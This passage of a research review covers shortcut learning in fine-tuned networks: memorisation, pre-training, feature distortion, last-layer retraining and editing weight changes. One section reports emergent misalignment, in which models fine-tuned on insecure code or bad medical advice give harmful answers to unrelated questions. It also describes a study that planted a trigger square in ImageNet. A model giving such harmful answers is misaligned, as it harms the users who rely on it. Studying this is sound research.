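The network could also reach 100% training accuracy by using the birds' shape. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan et al., 2020) proposes a reason why networks often don't. Core features such as shape tend to be noisy, because a bird may be half hidden or facing away, while a forest is easy to recognise. A network that relies on shape has to memorise every photograph in which the shape is unclear, and these occur in all groups, whereas one that relies on the background has to memorise only the minority examples. If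 training favours solutions that memorise less, it will favour relying on the background.

They proved a version of this for linear classifiers. When a linear classifier can fit all the training data, logistic regression without a penalty on the weights learns weights proportional to the smallest ones that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Each example contains its own random noise, and the classifier can memorise the example by putting weight on that noise, which makes the weights larger overall. With enough noise features, the noise in different examples is almost perpendicular, so memorising one example has almost no effect on the scores of the others.

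In the example of the 1,000 photographs, suppose the background and shape features are each +1 or −1. The background agrees with the label in 95% of cases, and the shape agrees in 90%, whatever the background. The noise vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The smallest weights that fit all the photographs are then about 0.67 on the background and 0.32 on the shape, plus the weights on the noise. A new photograph doesn't contain the memorised noise, so the feature with the larger weight determines the prediction. The classifier therefore always predicts the label that matches the background, and gets every new minority example wrong. If the shape always agreed with the label, the weight on the background would be less than 0.01.

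The theorem requires an extreme imbalance, with at most one minority example in 2,001, and a spurious feature with very little noise. Under these conditions, a classifier with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while one without noise features can stay below one quarter if training gives the minority groups extra weight.

### When a larger network does worse

Giving minority groups extra weight is a common remedy for shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues tested how well this works for models of different sizes, weighting the examples so that all four groups counted equally.

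| Dataset | Best small model: worst-group error | Models large enough to fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

Average test error improved with model size on both datasets. A small model can't memorise the exceptions to the spurious correlation, so giving them more weight forces it to learn a rule that covers them. A large model can memorise them instead. Worst-group error was poor at every size without the extra weight, so large models don't cause the problem, but they do prevent the extra weight from fixing it.

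Sagawa and colleagues got better results by discarding data until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network, which was trained on all the images with extra weight on the minority groups. With fewer majority examples, there are fewer photographs with unclear core features to memorise, so relying on the shortcut no longer has an advantage.

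On CelebA the researchers varied the width of a ResNet-10, and on Waterbirds they varied the size of a classifier on top of a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18. They didn't fully fine-tune a large pre-trained network in either experiment, so the results support the mechanism but don't measure its effect in ordinary fine-tuning.

### What language models learn from counterexamples

Pre-training could weaken this mechanism by making the core feature easier to detect. Early results seemed to show this, because pre-trained language models did better than models trained from scratch on test sets designed to defeat shortcuts. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*.

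They used two tasks, each with a shortcut based on shared words. In MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the sentences share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first. The HANS test set contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The doctor who thanked the lawyer left" does not imply "The lawyer left". In QQP, with 364,000 pairs of questions, the model decides whether both questions mean the same thing. The corresponding test set, PAWS, contains pairs that share words but differ in meaning, such as "Are cats smarter than dogs?" and "Are dogs smarter than cats?"

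BERT and RoBERTa are language models with the same architecture, and RoBERTa's pre-training used about ten times as much text. Accuracy after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs, was:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base from random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-Base, pre-trained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large, pre-trained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
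| RoBERTa-Base, pre-trained | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large, pre-trained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pre-training raised accuracy on HANS by 13 to 27 points but hardly helped on PAWS. The fine-tuning sets contain a few counterexamples to each shortcut. In 727 MNLI pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't entail it. In 247 QQP pairs, the two questions consist of the same words but differ in meaning. Tu and colleagues suspected that the pre-trained models had learned from these counterexamples during fine-tuning, rather than already being resistant to the shortcuts.

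To test this, they removed MNLI pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with those that shared the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, about 25,000 pairs, most pre-trained models were close to chance, as bad as the models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. Since 25,000 is far more than 727, pairs that share most but not all of their words probably help too.

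The weak results on PAWS have a similar explanation. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but with 11,990 PAWS examples, the models struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are longer and structurally more complex, so 247 counterexamples were probably too few to learn from.

Counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on the ordinary MNLI and QQP test data levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Someone who stops fine-tuning when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned much from the counterexamples.

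These results qualify the findings on model size. Larger pre-trained models did better on HANS, even without extra weight on the minority examples. Like any other large model, they had to fit the minority examples in training, but they evidently did so partly by learning patterns that also applied to new sentences. The benefit still depends on having enough minority examples of a kind the model can learn from.

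### Poor extrapolation and dataset bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) generalized this in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They distinguish two reasons why a model may fail on data from a different distribution. One is poor extrapolation, which can occur when the new data contain something absent from the training data, as when a model trained on daytime photographs is tested on nighttime ones. The other is dataset bias, where the new data contain nothing new but the training data were misleading. If 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model may fail when these proportions reverse, although it has seen all four combinations. Their rule of thumb is that pre-training can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias.

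Waterbirds is a case of dataset bias, because its training set contains birds of both kinds on both backgrounds.

The theoretical argument uses logistic regression, with weights w that start at some value w_init and change by gradient descent. The training inputs vary only along some directions, which span a subspace S. After training, the weights are

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to S).

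The vector w* lies in S and depends only on the training data. The proof has two steps:

1. The gradient of the loss is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number. Every update therefore lies in S, and the part of the weights perpendicular to S never changes.
2. Within S, the loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Gradient descent reaches this minimum from any starting point.

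Suppose photographs have three features (shape, background and darkness), and darkness is zero in all the training data. One model starts from pre-trained weights of (2, 0, 0) and another from random weights of (−0.3, 0.5, 1.4). After training, both have the same weights for shape and background, but the darkness weight is still 0 in the pre-trained model and 1.4 in the other. The pre-trained model therefore does better on photographs taken at night. However, its background weight is no longer zero, and it depends on the background exactly as much as the other model does.

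The theorem requires the loss to have a minimum, which excludes training data that a linear classifier can fit perfectly. It also assumes that the features are fixed, while fine-tuning a network changes them. Real fine-tuning often violates both conditions, and it usually stops while the model still depends on its starting point. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the rule of thumb to hold, but the evidence for it comes from experiments.

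### Testing the rule on images

A pre-trained model often does better on the new data just because it is more accurate overall. To correct for this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness. Among models trained from scratch, accuracy on the new data rises predictably with accuracy on the original data, and effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on the new data exceeds this trend. For example, if models trained from scratch that get 70% on the original data typically get 50% on the new data, a pre-trained model that gets 70% on the original data and 58% on the new data has an effective robustness of 8 points.

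They built four shifts from ImageNet, two of each kind:

| Change in the data | Kind of failure it tests | Benefit of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Half the training images have a tint specific to their class and the rest a random tint; at test time, all tints are random | Dataset bias | Close to zero |
| Half the classes are rare in training but common at test time | Dataset bias | Close to zero |
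| Random tints appear only at test time | Extrapolation | Substantial |
| Images are upside down only at test time | Extrapolation | Substantial |

The result held for both pre-trained models, CLIP and AugReg (another vision transformer), and for several ways of fine-tuning them. When CLIP started as a zero-shot classifier, very low learning rates or very few epochs preserved some effective robustness against a misleading tint. But they generally gave lower accuracy on both kinds of data, so few people would choose these settings.

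Pre-training did give some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint, which fits the language results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that with so few randomly tinted images, the task comes close to requiring extrapolation, and that the pre-trained models generalised better from those few. They explain the findings of Tu and colleagues in the same way. The rule of thumb therefore has exceptions, since pre-training can help a model make better use of rare counterexamples without removing the bias.

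Natural datasets rarely contain only one kind of shift, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in three related test sets. They used it to divide each test set into familiar images, which could have come from ImageNet, and unfamiliar images, which could not. On sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, 55 pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones, although the familiar groups contained only 162 sketches and 588 renditions. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that closely imitates the original, pre-training gave little benefit on either group. None of the 55 models had an effective robustness above 1.8 points on the full set, including one with a billion weights that was pre-trained on two billion images and captions.

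If pre-training and methods for reducing dataset bias solve different problems, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images from several world regions, with training images from 2002 to 2012 and test images from 2016 and 2017. They used CLIP for pre-training and a method that retrains only the last layer on balanced data to reduce the bias. Each gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods also corrected mostly different images.

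### Sixty-four images without the shortcut

Removing every bias from a large dataset is expensive. But if pre-training handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, and a small dataset is easier to clean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond.

In one study, researchers took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a second version of each, changing blond hair to brown or black, or the reverse. They kept only the changes within the hair, so the person's face, age and hairstyle could not reveal the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images had high average accuracy, and its effective robustness was much higher than that of the same model fine-tuned on all 162,770 CelebA training images. Effective robustness here compares worst-group accuracy with the trend for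 models trained from scratch. The model fine-tuned on 64 images also worked on men, although none appeared in those images.

Models trained from scratch on the edited images also gained effective robustness, but they needed many more images to reach a comparable accuracy. They generalised less well from women to men, as the rule of thumb predicts, because their training data contained no images of men.

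Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also produced a robust and accurate model, though the edited pairs worked better. In both cases, CLIP started from a classifier built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it could probably do much of the task before fine-tuning. Tasks that CLIP does less well before fine-tuning may need more images. The method also requires knowing which features are spurious, at least well enough to balance them in the data.

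### Feature distortion is a different problem

Fine-tuning can also hurt accuracy on new data when the training data contain no shortcut, because it distorts the features by changing them only along directions that the training data cover. Kumar and colleagues analyse a model with a linear feature extractor B and a head v, which predicts vᵀBx for an input x. The features change only along those directions because, as in logistic regression, each update to B is built from the training inputs.

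Suppose the correct answer is 3(x₁ + x₂) and pre-training has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The training data vary only in x₁, while x₂ is always zero. Linear probing multiplies the feature by 3, which gives the right answer everywhere. If full fine-tuning starts with a head of zero and takes very small steps, the head and the feature both grow until their product fits the training data. The head reaches about 1.59, and the feature becomes 1.88x₁ + x₂. The prediction is then 3x₁ + 1.59x₂, which is exact on the training data but only about half as large as it should be when x₂ varies and x₁ is zero.

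The damage comes from learning the head and the features at the same time. If linear probing sets the head to 3 first, the training error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. This is the reasoning behind their two-stage method. Across the datasets of Kumar and colleagues, the averages were:

| Method | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy on other distributions |
|---|---|---|
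| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

They also measured how far the features moved. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on average for images like the training data and by 0.0167 for images of other kinds of the same animals, such as polar bears instead of black bears. The first figure is larger, as predicted, but the difference is small. The two-stage method moved the features less than a tenth as far in both cases.

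Feature distortion and shortcut learning cause errors on different kinds of input. The theory of feature distortion concerns directions that the training data do not cover, so it explains poor extrapolation. In Waterbirds, the training data cover both backgrounds, and the network errs because one combination of bird and background is rare. Preserving the pre-trained features doesn't solve this, because a linear probe on perfectly preserved features can still give a large weight to the background. Cohen-Wang and colleagues included the two-stage method in their experiments with misleading tints and class frequencies, where its effective robustness was no higher than that of ordinary full fine-tuning.

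The two problems can occur together, and we cannot tell which one lowered a fine-tuned network's accuracy on new data from the accuracy alone. A test set that contains only familiar combinations in new proportions, such as Waterbirds, can separate them.

### Fine-tuning on many kinds of counterexample

Balancing the data requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* whether a model can learn to resist shortcuts that are absent from its fine-tuning data. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can pick up spurious correlations during pre-training.

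To find such correlations, the researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers selected those where a misleading feature seemed to explain the error, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. The researchers then generated images with and without the feature, and kept a question only if the feature lowered some model's accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. This left 124 correlations, each with one real image and ten generated ones that contain the misleading feature.

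On the real images, none of 15 models did better than the 40.7% expected from guessing. This partly reflects the selection, since the questions were chosen because GPT-4o had failed on them, and it doesn't show how often models make such errors in general use. The fine-tuning experiment is more informative because it tests models on correlations that were not in their fine-tuning data. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba:

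| Fine-tuning data | Real images with unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Real images with misleading features | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with misleading features | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images mixed with ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary questions only | 34.4% | 79.8% |

Fine-tuning on the generated images more than doubled accuracy on unseen correlations. A Llama model improved similarly, from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. A prompt that warned the models about misleading features also helped, but less. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the full set of real images from 37.9% to 51.6%.

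Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring distractions and looking at the whole scene. However, the losses on ordinary questions suggest that part of the gain may come from models learning to distrust obvious cues. The most obvious cue in every generated image points to a wrong answer, so this habit would help there, but it would hurt on ordinary questions, where such cues are usually right. Mixing in ordinary questions reduced both the losses and the gain. The test set is also small, with only about 25 correlations (a fifth of 124).

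This differs from the experiment with 64 CelebA images. The data there were balanced, so neither following the spurious feature nor doing the opposite helped the model predict the label. If the fine-tuning data contain only counterexamples, the feature becomes informative again, in the reverse direction.

### Removing the shortcut from the weights

Two methods from 2026 leave the training data alone and look for the shortcut in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model's weights. Both use the singular value decomposition, which writes the change to a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

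ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input, v, by adding to one direction in the layer's output, u. The singular values σ, ordered from largest to smallest, give the components' sizes.

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) deleted all but the largest components, without further training. They fully fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on four tasks, including MNLI, QQP and detecting toxic comments in CivilComments, where mentions of particular social groups often accompany the toxic label. They then measured the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups.

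Deleting the smaller components narrowed the gap in all 12 combinations of model and task and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The best settings kept 5% to 20% of the components. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but the largest reduction reported in the paper within the 2-point limit is 68%, or about threefold, and the smallest is 23%. Deleting the largest components or a random selection worked less well. LoRA, which restricts the change to a few components from the start, also worked less well.

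Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores the main patterns of the task in the large components and weaker, less consistent regularities in the small ones. Another possibility is that deleting components partly undoes the fine-tuning and restores the less biased original model. They tested an extreme case in which a marker preceded every negative film review in the training data. On balanced test data, the fine-tuned model had about 51% accuracy and a gap of about 83 points. Keeping 5% of the components raised accuracy to 87% and reduced the gap to about 4 points, almost the same as before fine-tuning. In this case the method worked by undoing the fine-tuning, but they don't know how much this contributed to the results on the other tasks.

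The method needs no group labels to delete components. But for each combination, Sun and Troitskii report the number of components to keep that reduces the gap most, and finding that number requires measuring the gap on data with known groups. Users without such data might choose a worse number.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the unwanted factor at the other end, in the largest component. Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

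1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA.
2. For each weight matrix, find the largest component of the change, with directions u and v.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model. At every step, remove the part of the gradient G that lies along this component, G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

GRASP keeps fine-tuning from increasing the model's use of these directions but leaves its existing use intact. Some earlier methods instead delete the directions from the model's activations.

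Their theorem gives conditions under which the largest component identifies the unwanted factor. The factor has to push the weights in nearly the same direction in every training example, and push them harder than the task does. The task should also involve many different skills, so that its effect spreads over many components. If the task dominates instead, the method could remove part of the task, so someone has to check what the component represents.

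They tested GRASP on three fine-tuning tasks with known side effects. Two cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Side effect: ordinary / GRASP | Performance on the task: ordinary / GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure computer code | 4.0% / 0.0% misaligned answers | 93.9% / 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% / 0.5% misaligned answers | 2.28 / 2.28 out of 5 |
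| Financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts | 0.473 / 0.397 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.77 / 0.99 out of 5 |

For insecure code and bad medical advice, performance means producing what the training data contain. In the political experiment, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336 before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed more than half of the drift. Models fine-tuned with GRASP also gave better financial advice than models fine-tuned the ordinary way, but both gave worse advice than the original model, which scored 1.69.

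The two methods seem to contradict each other about where fine-tuning stores a shortcut because they deal with different kinds of correlation. Every example in the insecure-code data has the same malicious character, so its effect accumulates in one large component, and the model has no counterexamples from which to learn to separate the character from the task. In CivilComments and MNLI, the spurious cue appears in only some examples and sometimes predicts the wrong label, so its effect may be weaker and less consistent. A component's size alone therefore doesn't show whether it contains a shortcut. Deleting small components could leave a dominant shortcut in place, and blocking the largest one could remove some of what the model learned about the task.

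## Whether the shortcut sits in the extractor or in the last layer

A classifier W g(x) can rely on the background for two reasons. The extractor g may not have learned the bird's shape, so the head W has no better feature to use. Or the extractor may supply both features while the head gives the background too much weight. If the problem is in the head, training a new one takes little compute and leaves an adversarially pre-trained extractor unchanged. Correcting the extractor means retraining it, which takes more compute and can destroy its robustness, as the experiments of Nern and colleagues showed.

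Researchers have retrained only the head, trained some layers on clean data and others on misleading data, and planted biases in the source data to see whether the biases survive adaptation. Their conclusions seem to conflict, largely because they replaced different parts of the network.

### Retraining only the head

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the shortcut usually sits in the last layer. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

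| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on images with matching backgrounds did badly on ordinary images. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on grey images, so its extractor must have contained usable features of the birds.

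Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, builds a new head from those features:

1. Fine-tune the network on the full training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the head and keep the extractor fixed.
3. Take a small held-out set with known groups. Keep every example from the smallest group and randomly drop examples from the others until all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new head to the features by logistic regression, with an ℓ1 penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
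5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the ten heads.

On Waterbirds this takes about 500 images. The extractor produces 2,048 features, so the penalty matters. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The table shows results for four datasets. In MultiNLI (also known as MNLI), a dataset of sentence pairs, the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never".

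| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy: before / after | Average accuracy: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 92.9% | 98.1% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 88.3% | 95.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 74.7% | 82.8% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 70.1% | 92.1% / 87.2% |

The largest gain on Waterbirds came from a network fine-tuned with ten times the usual penalty on large weights, the most extreme of eight training settings. A new head raised its worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%. The other seven networks started between 66.4% and 76.5% and ended between 89.0% and 93.1%. Retraining the head shrank the range across all eight networks from 52 points to five, so most of the difference between them came from their heads.

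### What the extractor contributes

Good features on Waterbirds may come from ImageNet instead of from fine-tuning. To separate the two, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted balanced heads to three kinds of extractor:

| Extractor | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet, never fine-tuned | 88.7% | 73.1% |
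| Trained on the target data from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

ImageNet contains many birds, and features pre-trained on it did fairly well on Waterbirds without fine-tuning. They did much worse on hair colour in CelebA, where fine-tuning on biased data added 15 points. The Waterbirds training set is also too small to train a good extractor from random weights, while CelebA's is large enough. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what a network learns from biased data, and CelebA is the better test.

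The new head also needs images that the extractor has not memorised. On CelebA, retraining the head on a balanced part of the original training set gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, while retraining it on held-out images gave 88.3%. When the extractor had not been trained on the minority images, retraining the head on training data gave 89.0%. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' account of memorisation, since the features of a memorised photograph may reflect that photograph more than the hair colour.

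Sometimes the extractor lacks the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and trained networks from random weights to recognise the vehicle. When the digit always agreed with the label, a last layer retrained on balanced data recognised the vehicle only about as accurately as one on top of an extractor trained on digits alone, which reached 61.4%. When the digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images, the retrained layer recognised the vehicle with high accuracy.

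Retraining the head is also not enough to correct a bias toward texture. When an object's shape and texture point to different classes, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the network's head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

### Features that mix the lesion and the patch

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

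| Group | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining. Retraining raised this group's accuracy by 21 points, but it lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch by 17 points, making them the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy of any group, and by that measure it rose only from 64.4% to 77.7%.

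The results also cast some doubt on the test. If the original network treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting them onto malignant lesions should have lowered its accuracy on those lesions, but accuracy stayed at about 65%. The pasted patches may not have looked enough like real ones. The new head may also have learned to treat a pasted patch as a sign of cancer, which would explain the 98.6%.

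Le and colleagues base their main objection on activation maps, which show where in an image the evidence for a prediction comes from. After retraining, the maps focused more on the lesion, but some still responded to the patch. Among individual features, some responded only to the lesion and others only to patches or irrelevant areas such as the image border. Mixed features responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of features but kept some mixed ones. A linear head can only scale a mixed feature as a whole, so it cannot keep the response to the lesion while removing the response to the patch.

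Le and colleagues caution that this result may not apply to other datasets and that activation maps can be inaccurate. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) suggests how such mixing could arise. Many convolutional networks average each feature over all positions in the image just before the head. In images that combined CIFAR-10 objects with spurious MNIST digits, the responses to object and digit were separate before this averaging and mixed afterwards. A new head raised the network's score only from 69.9% to 81.6%, where a higher score means that predictions depend less on the digit.

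Similarly, *SWiFT* (2025), a study of bias in medical classifiers, found that training only the last layer usually gave better classification and less bias than full fine-tuning. Last-layer training classified poorly in some cases, which the study attributes to extractors that had not captured the core features or had not separated them from the biased ones.

### Balanced data as the explanation

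Some earlier studies had found that a new head helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. This suggested that the two-stage procedure itself counteracts shortcuts. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the new head helped in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

They first suspected neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of each class toward a single average. Majority groups would dominate that average, while the features of held-out images would stay spread out and allow a fairer boundary. But collapse did not occur on any of the four benchmarks within the usual training time, or after more than three times as many steps. According to the theory, the new head would also approach the widest-margin boundary, but it was still far from it after ten times the usual number of steps.

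Group balance explained the results better. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data constant. A new head gave significant gains only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Its worst-group accuracy was similar to that of a whole network trained on equally balanced data. When balance and data quantity were controlled, the accuracies with and without retraining had an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and roughly 0.75 to 0.8 on CelebA and MultiNLI.

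On Waterbirds, the earlier gains came instead from using held-out images from the standard validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they came from the original networks' sampling method, which lowers worst-group accuracy and so left more room for the new head to improve it. Another method, which does not use group labels, gives extra weight to held-out examples on which the original network does poorly, and these often come from minority groups.

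Retraining the head therefore works because relying on the shortcut no longer helps on balanced data. Retraining only the head on balanced data also gives similar results to training the whole network on it, which suggests that biased training did little lasting damage to the extractors on these benchmarks. Hill and colleagues say it remains an open question how ordinary training learns both core and spurious features, and how the new head shifts weight between them.

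### Training some layers on clean data

Retraining the last layer can correct a shortcut that originated in the extractor, so successful retraining doesn't show where the shortcut came from. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) addressed this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by training different parts of the same network on different data. They used clean data, in which the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label, and skewed data, in which it nearly always matches the label.

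With two parts, an extractor and a head, there are four combinations. Tsoy and Konstantinov compare their error rates on clean test images:

encoding = error(skewed extractor, skewed head) − error(clean extractor, skewed head)

forgetting = error(skewed extractor, clean head) − error(clean extractor, clean head)

Spurious-feature encoding measures how much the skewed extractor increases a head's reliance on the shortcut. Core-feature forgetting measures how much accuracy the model loses even when its head is trained on clean data, because the extractor no longer represents the core feature well enough.

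Attaching a new head to a finished extractor would change more than the data, because the two parts normally develop together. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train two copies of the network at once. To combine a clean extractor with a skewed head, they proceed as follows:

1. Start both copies from the same weights.
2. At each step, take a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of it.
3. Update the clean copy on the clean batch and the mixed copy on the skewed batch.
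4. Overwrite the extractor of the mixed copy with that of the clean copy, and return to the second step.

The mixed copy's head then learns only from skewed images, and its extractor only from clean ones. Swapping the two kinds of data gives the opposite combination.

These are approximate error rates for a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, inferred from the published figures. In the skewed data, 127 of every 128 images had a matching background and the rest had a random one.

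| | Clean head | Skewed head |
|---|---|---|
| Clean extractor | 2.1% | 2% |
| Skewed extractor | 7% | 18.2% |

Skewed data raised the error by 16 points. A clean head removed about two thirds of this increase, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' results. A clean extractor removed nearly all of it, even though the head was trained on skewed images. Representing backgrounds does little to reduce an extractor's training error when they are random, so the head cannot easily use them. The shortcut depends on both the extractor and the head.

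The pattern held across three datasets and four architectures. A clean head removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error. A clean extractor removed nearly all of it on Waterbirds and on CIFAR-10 images watermarked with a digit, and at least 82% on CelebA. An ImageNet extractor is not clean in this sense, because backgrounds help to recognise many ImageNet classes.

### Which layers encode and which forget

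Tsoy and Konstantinov then divided each network into six blocks and moved the boundary between the clean and skewed parts one block at a time. The table shows how much each block added to encoding and forgetting in ResNet-18, as a share of the extra error. Block 1 is the first layer and block 6 is the head.

| Measure and dataset | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
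| Encoding, CIFAR-10 watermark | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 7% | 12% | 19% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Encoding, CelebA | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 watermark | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deeper layers mostly forget the core feature. "Shallow" is relative here, since the first layer did little and most of the encoding on CelebA happened just before the head, probably because gender is a more complex feature than a watermark. But in a small vision transformer, blocks 2 and 3 did 80% of the watermark encoding.

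No single block was responsible for the shortcut. On the watermarked images, keeping one block clean while training the rest on skewed data removed at most 76% of the extra error. Training only one block on skewed data caused at most 10% of it. For the vision transformer, the reductions from keeping each block clean in turn add up to about 151% of the extra error, presumably because the shortcut depends on several blocks together and cleaning any one of them disrupts it.

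Where encoding took place depended mainly on the dataset and architecture, so advice to freeze or retrain a particular layer may fail on a different dataset or network. Forgetting depended more on the strength of the correlation and the optimiser. The measurements also helped predict when freezing a block or changing its learning rate would reduce the shortcut.

To test the extractor's role across tasks, *BiasFlow* (2026) trained an extractor on hair colour in CelebA while weakening its use of gender, then froze it and trained a new head to recognise smiles from ordinary, biased data. Worst-group accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 74.0% when the extractor's use of gender had not been weakened. The researchers call the transfer result mixed and do not claim to know what caused the gain.

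### Planting a bias in the source data

So far the bias was in the target data, but a network can also inherit one from its source task, just as it can inherit fragile features from ImageNet. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and pre-trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They adapted the network to other tasks whose training images contained no squares, then added squares to the test images and measured how often a correct prediction became wrong.

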